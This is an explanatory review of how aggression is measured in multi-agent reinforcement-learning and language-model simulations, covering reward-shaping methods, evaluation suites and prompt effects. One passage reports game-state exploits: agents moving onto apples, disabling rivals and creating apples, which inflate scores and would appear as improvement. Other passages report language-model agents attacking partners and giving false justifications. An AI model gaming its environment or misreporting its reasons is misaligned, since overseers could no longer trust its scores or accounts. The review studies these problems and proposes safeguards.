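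The method also needs information that a real robot may lack. The program was given the cat's position even when the cat was outside the robot's view, and it treated whatever is bad for the robot as bad for the cat.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, published in 2018, adjusts each agent's reward for differences between agents, whatever caused them:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

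The first deduction, which the paper compares to envy, applies when other agents earn more than agent $i$, and the second, which it compares to guilt, applies when they earn less. Rewards arrive at different times, so agents compare running totals in which rewards count for less as they age.

Envy can give an agent a reason to harm others. The paper's games have five agents and a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target with each hit. Suppose one agent has 18 points and the other four have 10 each. With α = 5, one of the values that worked best in the paper, an envious agent with 10 points loses 10 to envy (5/4 × 8), which leaves 0. If it hits the leader, it has 9 points and is 1 point behind three others, so it loses 3.75 to envy, which leaves 5.25. The hit raises the shooter's adjusted reward even though the group loses 51 points.

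Envy and guilt had different effects in two games. In Harvest, a version of the commons game, a single envious agent among five could fine the others enough to keep the apples growing. The group ate more apples than ordinary agents did, but lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Guilt helped only a little. In Clean Up, envy did not help, but guilt worked much better. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, and the group earned a large total reward without such losses.

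The paper plots apples eaten and total reward in Harvest, but not hits. Each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51 points and only apples raise it, so a reader with the underlying data could calculate the number of hits from the difference between apples eaten and total reward.

A smaller experiment measured harmful choices directly. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the richer agent's uneaten apples but gained it none. Ordinary agents didn't press the button, but envious agents did. Envy therefore increased aggression here, even though it preserved the food supply in Harvest. The weakness of guilt is instead that agents without it can exploit those that have it. Groups in which only some agents had it did not cooperate reliably.

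A third approach links an agent's reward to another's bodily state. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, and Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave each agent an energy level and a "drive", a number that grows as energy moves away from its ideal. Agents earn reward by reducing their drive. A coupled agent's drive includes half of its partner's:

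$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}$$

In the simplest game, only one agent has food, which it can eat or pass to its partner. An agent with high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low energy on each step, and the episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. Low energy gives a drive of about 3.0 and high energy about 0.05. Feeding a hungry partner therefore earns a coupled agent about 1.5 points before scaling, while an uncoupled agent earns nothing and risks going hungry.

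Agents that could see their partner's energy but were not coupled to it rarely passed food, while coupled agents passed it often enough to keep both alive. In the 2025 paper, agents also inferred their partner's energy from an outward signal, using a decoder they had trained on their own signals. In a grid where the agent had to carry food to its partner, pairs survived for an average of about 350 steps without coupling and 2,147 with it. When the coupled agent also received information about its partner's state, the average rose to between 2,625 and 2,812, depending on the form of the information.

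These experiments measured only helping. The agents had no harmful action, so longer survival doesn't show that coupling reduces aggression.

A coupling weight of 0.5 would not stop the attack in the invented tagging game. If the target loses the same 3 apples that the shooter gains, the coupling reduces the shooter's net gain from 2 to 0.5, so the shooter still benefits from tagging. The weight would have to exceed two-thirds to turn that gain into a loss. The same deduction would apply to hitting back, so strong coupling could train an agent not to defend itself against an uncoupled rival.

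### Learning from what the group punishes

Agents can also learn which behaviour to punish from one another. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents on a shared record of who had zapped whom. The method has four steps:

1. Whenever an agent is able to fire and another is in range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
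2. Each agent uses everyone's records to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would fire in a given situation.
3. An agent earns a bonus for firing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and pays a penalty twice as large for firing when it doesn't.
4. After 50 million steps, the classifiers stop learning.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in a version of Allelopathic Harvest and a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. In both, the group does best when enough agents work and all of them share the same goal, such as planting one colour of berry. An agent's own colour shows what work it last did, or turns grey after it eats, so the classifier can learn to recognise likely free-riders.

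The total number of zaps stayed level in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up. Total reward still increased in both games, even after subtracting the losses from zaps and excluding the bonuses. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents were using zaps differently. They found that agents in Allelopathic Harvest had become more likely to zap free-riders and agents planting a rival colour than agents planting the dominant colour.

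Agents earn the bonus only by firing, which helps explain why the zaps continued. A classifier trained on zaps also can't distinguish punishment from competition. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest pattern may simply be zapping any agent that might compete for a visible berry. The bonus would then reward behaviour that researchers usually call selfish. Some groups of agents settled on planting blue berries, which none of the agents preferred.

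Self-defence probably became harder as well. The classifier takes a single image as input, and an agent's colour in that image shows its work, not whether it has just attacked someone. An agent that hits back at an attacker whose colour is approved is therefore likely to receive the penalty.

The results also depend on when the classifier learns and which zaps it learns from. In Clean Up, when the classifier kept learning throughout training, reward rose early and then fell quickly, possibly because once agents stopped doing something the group punished, the classifier had no new examples of it and stopped classifying it as disapproved of. Agents that learned only from zaps they had observed themselves still did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as agents that learned from the full record.

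Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, supplied the norm themselves, much as the marks in Köster and colleagues' berry world do. Groups of five agents played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, agents could punish a player. Punishing a defector was just, and punishing a cooperator was unjust. The researchers compared two payment schemes:

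| Target's last move | Target's change in reward | Punisher's change, first scheme | Punisher's change, second scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | −3 | −3 | +2 |
| Cooperated | −3 | −10 | −10 |

Under the first scheme, agents didn't learn to punish and no type of population learned to cooperate. Justified punishment improved an agent's reputation, and in some populations agents could choose partners by reputation, but this didn't make up for the loss. Under the second scheme, the extra payment led every type of population to cooperate.

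Dasgupta and Musolesi also varied who could punish. In direct punishment, players punish their own partners, while in third-party punishment, agents outside the game do so. They ran each arrangement 20 times for 2,000 episodes.

| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Punishment at the end | Total reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Lowest | Lowest, and almost all just | Highest |
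| Outsiders | Higher | Higher, with some unjust | Lower |
| Both | Highest, and reached fastest | Higher, with some unjust | Lowest |

With direct punishment, agents at first punished many cooperators. Punishment of defectors began to rise after about 140 episodes, and cooperation rose rapidly at around episode 350. Punishment then fell because agents had fewer defectors to punish at a profit. Because cooperation rose at the same time, the fall in punishment is good evidence that aggression fell.

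Under the second scheme, a just punishment lowers the two agents' combined reward by 1 point and an unjust one lowers it by 13. A few unjust punishments can therefore outweigh the gains from extra cooperation, which explains how the most cooperative populations ended with the lowest total reward.

Some unjust punishment may have been accidental. At the end of training, the network that decided whether to punish still chose at random a fifth of the time, which alone would lead agents to punish about a tenth of the cooperators they judged. It is unclear how almost all punishment in the populations with direct punishment could then have been just, unless the figures exclude random choices.

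Direct punishment also preserved a form of self-defence, because an exploited agent could punish its partner. But it could do so only after the loss, and under the reward scheme it gained by retaliating. Designers of a beam world would need a reliable way to identify the aggressor before they could reward agents for hitting back.

### Returning group scores to a language model

In the experiments so far, the agents changed their policies in many small steps in response to reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, from March 2026, has a language model write the whole policy as a Python program instead. Ten agents run identical copies of the program for 1,000 steps in Gathering or Clean Up. Three times, the model receives its previous program with the results and writes an improved version.

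One version of the feedback contains only the average reward per agent. The other adds efficiency, equality, sustainability and Peace, with a short definition of each. In both versions, the model's instructions are to maximise reward per agent, so the group scores serve only as information. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three independent runs per setting and five random seeds for each evaluation. Below, efficiency means the group's total reward per step.

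| Game and model | Efficiency, reward only | Efficiency, with group scores | Equality, reward only | Equality, with group scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clean Up, Claude | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Clean Up, Gemini | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Total reward rose most clearly in Clean Up. The paper's explanation is that a group can earn the same low reward with too few cleaners or too many. Low sustainability indicates the first problem and low equality the second, so the extra scores indicate how the model should change its program. The evidence is limited because each setting had only three runs, and the ranges overlap in all four comparisons.

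With both kinds of feedback, Gemini's programs collected apples in Gathering at close to the maximum possible rate, which left almost no room to improve. The map has about 120 apple spots, each of which refills 25 steps after an agent empties it, so the group can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step (120/25).

The results table contains no Peace values, although the model received them, and the evidence on aggression comes from example programs. One Gathering program, produced with group scores as feedback, divided the map into territories and never fired. Another, produced with reward alone, assigned each agent a strip of the map but also included rules for finishing off rivals, chasing wounded ones and fleeing when the agent was one hit from removal. The paper says these fights wasted steps, but it doesn't count shots or compare how often programs under each kind of feedback used the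 beam.

The experiment also cannot show that the Peace score caused the difference, because the model received all four group scores together. The prompt describes Peace as the absence of aggressive beaming, but a program for Gathering could fire constantly and still keep a perfect Peace score as long as no target was hit twice.

The peaceful program did not need to defend itself because every agent ran the same code. A program that never fires can't remove an attacker, and the example program that could flee from one came from feedback that included only reward. Bots trained to be aggressive would be a harder test of the peaceful program.

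For comparison, the paper includes a simpler learning agent trained on half its own reward plus half the group's average, minus a penalty for using the beam. Its efficiency in Gathering was 0.77, compared with 1.29 for a hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never fires. This result is weak evidence about penalties in general, because the agent used a small table of situations instead of a neural network and may have been poor at finding apples.

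A further risk is that a policy can cheat by altering the game, because it receives the live game object, which it is only supposed to read. The paper reports no sign of such cheating in the main experiments. But Claude Opus 4.6 produced five exploits when asked to look for them. The table shows what one cheating agent earned in Clean Up, playing with nine agents that ran either the simple apple-collecting program or an optimised one.

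| Change to the game | Reward among simple collectors | Reward among optimised agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 104 |
| Moves itself onto apples | 34 | 1,000 |
| Disables the other agents | 103 | 103 |
| Removes the waste | 765 | 765 |
| Creates apples | 999 | 999 |
| Combined attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Disabling the other agents gained nothing against the optimised ones, because it also removed the agents that cleaned the river. Disabling sets the other agents' time out of play to infinity, so it would do serious harm without any shots. A log of hits would not record this harm, but Peace should fall to about 1 out of 10.

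Creating apples, by contrast, raised efficiency among simple collectors to 5.99, higher than any legitimate program achieved, and sustainability to 500.5. The program would appear to have improved to a language model that received these scores as feedback. Possible safeguards include giving the policy a read-only view of the game, checking for unexpected changes to the game's state, and running the policy in a separate process.

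## Using the measures to evaluate agents

Most of the scores so far come from agents playing with their training partners. These agents may leave one another alone only because they all learned to, and may behave very differently when an unfamiliar agent attacks. A fair evaluation therefore needs unfamiliar partners, which Google DeepMind's Melting Pot suite provides.

### Focal and background agents

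Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, explain the idea with self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they have to cope with both. The suite tests learning agents in a similar way:

1. Researchers train their agents, the focal agents, in a game for as long as they like.
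2. The suite supplies background agents, already trained, which the focal agents have never met.
3. A test puts focal and background agents in the same game, and the focal agents can't learn during it.
4. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

The mixture can take three forms.

| Test | Who plays | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly focal agents, with a few background agents | Does the group cope with strangers? |
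| Visitor | Mostly background agents, with a few focal agents | Does a newcomer fit in with the group? |
| Universalisation | Copies of a single focal agent | What if everyone behaved like this? |

With $N$ agents in the game, $m$ of them focal, the headline score is

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward, and $c_i$ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a background agent, so the sum excludes the background agents' rewards.

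Territory: Rooms, one of the suite's games, applies this to aggression. Each agent starts in its own room, earns reward from the resources it claims, and can zap its neighbours. The background agents became aggressive after training alongside agents that earned extra reward for zapping. One test places one of these background agents in a group of focal agents, which have to defend themselves without attacking one another. Another places a focal agent in a group of the aggressive agents.

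A focal agent that never zaps may do badly in both tests, and this would be a real weakness. Across the suite, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own reward. This may be because agents with generous partners never have to learn to protect themselves.

### Whose losses count

An agent can also raise its headline score by attacking. Suppose nine agents play a game like Territory: Rooms, and eight of them are background agents. The table gives invented rewards for three ways of filling the ninth place.

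| Ninth agent | Its reward | Average reward of the other eight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another background agent | 48 | 48 | 432 |
| Peaceful focal agent | 30 | 50 | 430 |
| Aggressive focal agent | 90 | 40 | 410 |

The aggressive agent's headline score is three times the peaceful agent's. Compared with the first row, the aggressive agent gained 42 points and the other eight agents lost a total of 64, but the headline score includes only the gain.

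The share of victims' losses that counts towards the score depends on the composition of the group. A lone visitor can attack only background agents, so none of its victims' losses lower the score. In a resident test with eight focal agents and one background agent, seven of the eight agents that a focal agent could attack are also focal, so most of the losses count if it attacks at random, but none count if it attacks only the background agent. In a universalisation test every loss counts, but an attack that moves 10 points from one copy to another leaves the average unchanged.

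Agapiou and colleagues, who describe version 2.0 of the suite, keep focal reward as the main score because it suits all the games. The total reward of all players is unsuitable for zero-sum games, where it is always zero. For practical applications, they suggest two secondary metrics, the average reward of the background agents and the inequality among them. They propose the average reward as an indicator of how trained agents might affect people.

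Both metrics need only the rewards, so a researcher can calculate them for games that keep no record of zaps. In the invented example, the background average falls by 8 points when the aggressive agent takes the ninth player slot. Measuring inequality also shows how evenly the loss was spread, because an average of 40 could mean that all eight background agents earned 40, or that seven earned 45 and one earned 5.

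In Territory: Rooms, a fall in the background agents' average reward is ambiguous because those agents attack too. A focal agent that hits back lowers its attacker's reward, just as an unprovoked attack would, so the researcher needs hits labelled as retaliatory or unprovoked to tell the two apart. An agent can also lower the others' rewards without zapping anyone, by claiming resources first. Reporting focal reward, background reward and unprovoked hits per active step together would distinguish most of these cases.

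Two details of the experiments in version 2.0 would affect any aggression score a researcher added to them. Agapiou and colleagues trained each type of agent three times in each game, which is very few runs for behaviour that can differ from seed to seed. They also filled each focal place by drawing from the trained agents with replacement, so one agent could occupy several places and meet copies of itself. A group of copies may be unusually peaceful or violent, but averaging over many draws reduces this problem.

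### Cooperation measures in SocialJax

Other suites report behaviour as well as reward. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine social dilemma games, most derived from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. They chose a cooperation measure for each game.

| Game | Measure |
|---|---|
| Coins | Coins collected of the agent's own colour |
| Commons Harvest (three versions) | Apples left on the map |
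| Clean Up | River tiles cleaned |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined, which takes several agents |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten, which reward only the other agents |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received from others |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Cooperative resources collected |

None of these measures counts zaps or hits. In Coins, an agent harms its partner by taking a coin of the partner's colour. Suppose one agent collects 20 coins of its own colour and none of its partner's, and another collects 20 of each. The measure counts only coins of the agent's own colour, so both agents score 20, although the second has harmed its partner 20 times. Separately counting the coins of the partner's colour that each agent takes would show the difference.

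The number of apples left on the map can be an even more misleading sign of cooperation. In the closed version of Commons Harvest, an agent can guard a room full of apples by zapping anyone who tries to enter. In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, tagging preserved the apples, so a violent group could score higher on this measure than a peaceful one.

The suite's Schelling diagrams come closer to measuring harm. They plot the average reward of cooperators and defectors against the number of other agents that cooperate. Suppose that in a five-agent game a cooperator earns 20 when the other four cooperate and 14 when only three do. If one agent switches to defection, each remaining cooperator's reward falls by 6. This figure includes every kind of harm, whether or not anyone fired, but it is an average for a class of policies and can't show which agents a particular agent harmed.

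Guo and colleagues report that training is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's standard code, on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics card. Researchers could use the time saved to train more populations, since aggression studies often have too few.

### Language-model agents in a world without food

Some recent studies put language models into simulated worlds. These agents have already learned behaviour from text, so researchers don't train them in the world. Instead, they write a prompt that describes the rules, and the model replies with an action at each step.

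*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. Moving takes 2 units of energy and staying still takes 1. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also send messages, reproduce, share energy, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

To test behaviour under extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They ran these trials with a standard prompt, then with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or with sharing.

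| Model and version | Attack, standard | Attack, "game" | Sharing, standard | Sharing, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (listed as April 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
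| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 preview) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025 preview) | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, so there were probably six trials per cell, although the paper doesn't give the number. GPT-4o's 83.3 percent would then be five trials out of six, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to almost 100 percent. Attacks fell from five to one with the "game" sentence, which suggests that the sentence had an effect, but if it had none, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

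The denominator matters here too, because an agent that stays still has enough energy for about 20 steps and so has many chances to attack in one trial. If the pair had an 8.5 percent chance of an attack on each of 20 steps, an attack would occur in about 83 percent of trials. A reader could easily mistake the published figure for the chance that GPT-4o attacks at any one opportunity.

The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive. The table gives little support for this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro under the standard prompt. (The paper's text says that Flash stopped attacking under the standard prompt, but its table shows that it stopped under the "game" prompt.)

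The results also don't show how attacks change with scarcity, because the paper reports attack rates only for the world without food. In longer simulations with food, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked and GPT-4.1-mini did not, but the paper presents these results as plots. Those simulations also had up to 60 agents and lasted 1,000 steps, so scarcity was not the only difference. A proper comparison would keep two agents and vary only the food supply.

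With no food, agents that did not attack starved, and in many trials the two agents searched for energy together until both ran out. An attack could only delay the attacker's starvation, although the agents could not know that no food would appear. The results therefore show how models behave in an emergency, and a model that attacks then may never attack when it has enough food.

### How far the prompt drives the result

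It is safer to treat an attack rate as a result of both the model and the prompt than of the model alone. The "game" prompt lowered GPT-4o's attack rate but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's lower rate as a sign that its usual attacks reflect real survival instincts, but if the rate had gone up, someone could as easily have argued that a game frees the model from its normal restraint.

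Masumori and Ikegami stress that the standard prompt contains no instruction to survive. But it tells agents that they die without energy and that they can "attack and kill" others to get it, and the reply form has a line for naming a target. They report that early tests with milder wording, such as "attack" alone, gave similar behaviour, but they don't give the figures. It would be useful to test a prompt that mentions the attack action without saying that it provides energy.

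Prompts can specify much more than this. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hunter-gatherer society in which each agent runs on GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version) and follows written instructions about its morals. Agents collect plants, hunt, share health points, rob and fight. Each run starts with eight agents, two of each moral type.

| Moral type | Whom it cares about | What its prompt says about harming others |
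|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Only itself | It may lie, steal, manipulate or fight |
| Kin-focused | Its family | It may rob, attack or kill others for its family's benefit |
| Reciprocal | Those who care about others in return | Nothing explicit |
| Universal | Everyone | It must never rob or fight, even in retaliation |

Only the selfish agents robbed anyone, but this is very weak evidence about GPT-5-mini's own tendencies because the universal agents had instructions not to rob. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents are following instructions, but they are interested in which types survive, which the prompts don't specify. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents survived in three of four runs, universal agents in two, selfish agents in one and kin-focused agents in none.

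GPT-5 was also used to test whether rewording the prompts mattered. It tried to identify each agent's moral type from the agent's behaviour. Its accuracy was 0.89 with the original prompts and 0.87 and 0.86 with two rewritten versions. The agents therefore stayed recognisable, but the test didn't count attacks. If a rewrite halved the number of fights among selfish agents, GPT-5 might still recognise them from their refusal to share.

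The same limitation applies to the newer models in the version of the paper accepted for a 2026 conference. Accuracy was 0.86 with Qwen-3.5 and 0.87 with Kimi-K2.5, over eight runs each, and kin-focused agents were the most successful type with all three models. The comparison gives no attack rates, so it can't show whether the newer models are more or less violent. A better test would change only the sentences about harming others and count fights per agent per step.

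### A stated motive for an attack

Language-model agents can give reasons for what they do, which most grid-world agents cannot. In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent proposed at the first step that the others help it eliminate the two selfish agents, writing that "they are threats to us". A kin-focused agent killed one of the selfish agents at step 10, and by step 15 it had worked with the reciprocal agent to eliminate the other.

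The run had only just begun when the reciprocal agent made its proposal, so neither selfish agent had attacked anyone yet. A rule that checks for earlier hits would have found nothing to retaliate against. The message gives the motive as removing competitors before they do harm, which the log alone would not show.

This message is better evidence of intent than an explanation given afterwards. It came before the attacks and named both targets, both of whom died. The attacks also took sustained effort. An agent starts with 20 health points and a successful blow takes 6, so killing an agent at its starting health takes four successful blows. Between agents of equal ability, each attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time, so a kill takes nearly seven attempts on average. The attacker loses 1 health point with every attempt and, unlike in robbery, gains none. Random actions would be unlikely to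 produce this pattern.

However, the kin-focused agent, not the agent that wrote the message, struck the fatal blow at step 10. Its prompt already allowed it to kill outsiders for its family's benefit, so its motive may have been different from the one in the message.

The prompts also encourage agents to consider violence. After every step, each agent fills in a memory form with a section for planning retaliation against hunters who don't share their prey. The form lists robbing and fighting as methods, and a fight to the death as a possible goal. A separate prompt checks whether the agent has followed through on its retaliation. The reciprocal agent's prompt doesn't tell it to kill selfish agents, so the plan was partly its own, but its instructions already included the idea of organised violence.

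Written reasons can also be wrong. In the Sugarscape-style study, GPT-4o was the most frequent attacker, and the paper quotes an agent that justified its attack partly by writing that the other agent had already attacked it. The rules describe an attack as killing its target, so either attacks can fail or the agent's claim was false. The event log would show which. Agents in that study also had to describe their "thoughts and feelings" at every step, so the model would have produced an explanation whatever caused its action.

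A stated motive is much stronger evidence if it predicts what the agent does when circumstances change. If an agent writes that it is attacking for energy, the researcher can restore the world to the moment before the attack, put food beside the agent and run the step again many times. If the attacks stop, the result supports the stated motive. If they continue at the same rate, something other than energy is driving them.

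Zhou and colleagues came close to such a test by hiding each agent's moral type from the others. They report that this delayed the elimination of selfish agents by about 30 steps, which is consistent with the labels having triggered the attacks. But food was abundant in the runs with hidden types and scarce during the attack described above, so either difference could have caused the delay. Hiding the types while keeping food scarce would separate the two effects.

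### Aggression in written scenarios

*"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"* (Fu, October 2026) measures aggression in short written scenes rather than in a simulated world of resources. DeepSeek-V3, a language model first released in December 2024, played four eight-year-old boys in 1,920 simulations. In one scene, a classmate bumps into the boy and muddies his new shoes. A language model then rated the resulting text for qualities such as anger, empathy and desire for revenge, with the boy's identity hidden.

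Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, an angry response to provocation, from proactive aggression, a calculated way of getting something. Fu wrote four fictional boys, one with each kind of aggression, one with both, and one with neither. Ratings run from 0 to 10.

| Boy's written character | Anger | Retaliation | Selfishness | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 7.32 | 7.43 | 5.98 | 8.20 |
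| Proactive | 1.36 | 0.62 | 6.87 | 0.43 |
| Both | 5.27 | 7.58 | 8.22 | 0.40 |
| Not aggressive | 1.33 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 9.03 |

The differences are very large, but the instructions had mostly specified them. The reactive boy is described as lashing out before he can think and almost always assuming that others hurt him on purpose, and his rating for assuming hostile intent was 9.91. Hiding the boy's identity from the rater prevents one kind of bias, but his behaviour still depends on the description that produced it. The results show that DeepSeek-V3 can keep to a detailed character, which is useful to know before simulating a classroom.

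Ratings of this kind also measure something different from a count of harmful acts. In one scene, the boy and his friends lock an unpopular classmate in a toilet stall and pour water over him. The attack is part of the scene as given, so all four boys, including the non-aggressive one, have taken part in it before they say anything. A count of attacks would treat them equally, but the ratings capture how they respond, and the non-aggressive boy makes an excuse and backs away.

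The closest measure to a behaviour count is the number of packs of sweets the boy gives each teammate in a scene where he shares eight packs between himself and three teammates. This was among the least consistent measures across random seeds, with reliability between 0.11 and 0.39, while many of the ratings had reliability above 0.9. The low reliability could mean that the model behaved erratically, but it could also mean that nearly every boy gave each teammate two packs, because reliability compares the differences between boys and scenes with the differences between repeats.

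Fu's significance tests treat each run as a separate observation, with 60 to 180 runs per boy for each measure. But there is only one written character of each kind, so the repeated runs show how consistently the model plays that boy. Testing a claim about reactive aggression in general would require many different reactive characters. Fu also notes that the simulated boys differed clearly in all eight scenes, whereas interviews with real children separated the groups adequately in only five.

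### What an evaluation should report

The table lists the facts a reader needs to interpret an aggression score. The entries are for agent A in the invented event log, assuming that the four agents trained together and that the log covers one episode from one training run.

| Item | What to state | Agent A in the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | What it does to the target, and any reward or penalty for using it | A beam that removes its target for 10 steps |
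| Opportunity | When the agent could have harmed someone | 80 steps in play, at most 45 of them with another agent within reach |
| Denominator | What the count is divided by | 5 shots in 80 active steps, or 0.0625 per step |
| Labels | The rule, its window and how the result changes with it | Unprovoked hits: 4 of 4 with a 10-step window, 3 with 20 steps, 2 with 60 steps |
| Partners | Whom the agent met, and whether it had trained with them | B, C and D, all from its own training group |
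| Baseline | The score expected without learned aggression | About 1 shot from random exploration |
| Seeds | The number of independent training runs, as well as episodes | One run and one episode |

For language-model agents, the report should also give the exact model version and the full prompt, including any sentence that permits or forbids harm. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials with one prompt and in 16.7 percent when the prompt had one more sentence, so an attack rate is very hard to interpret or repeat without the prompt.
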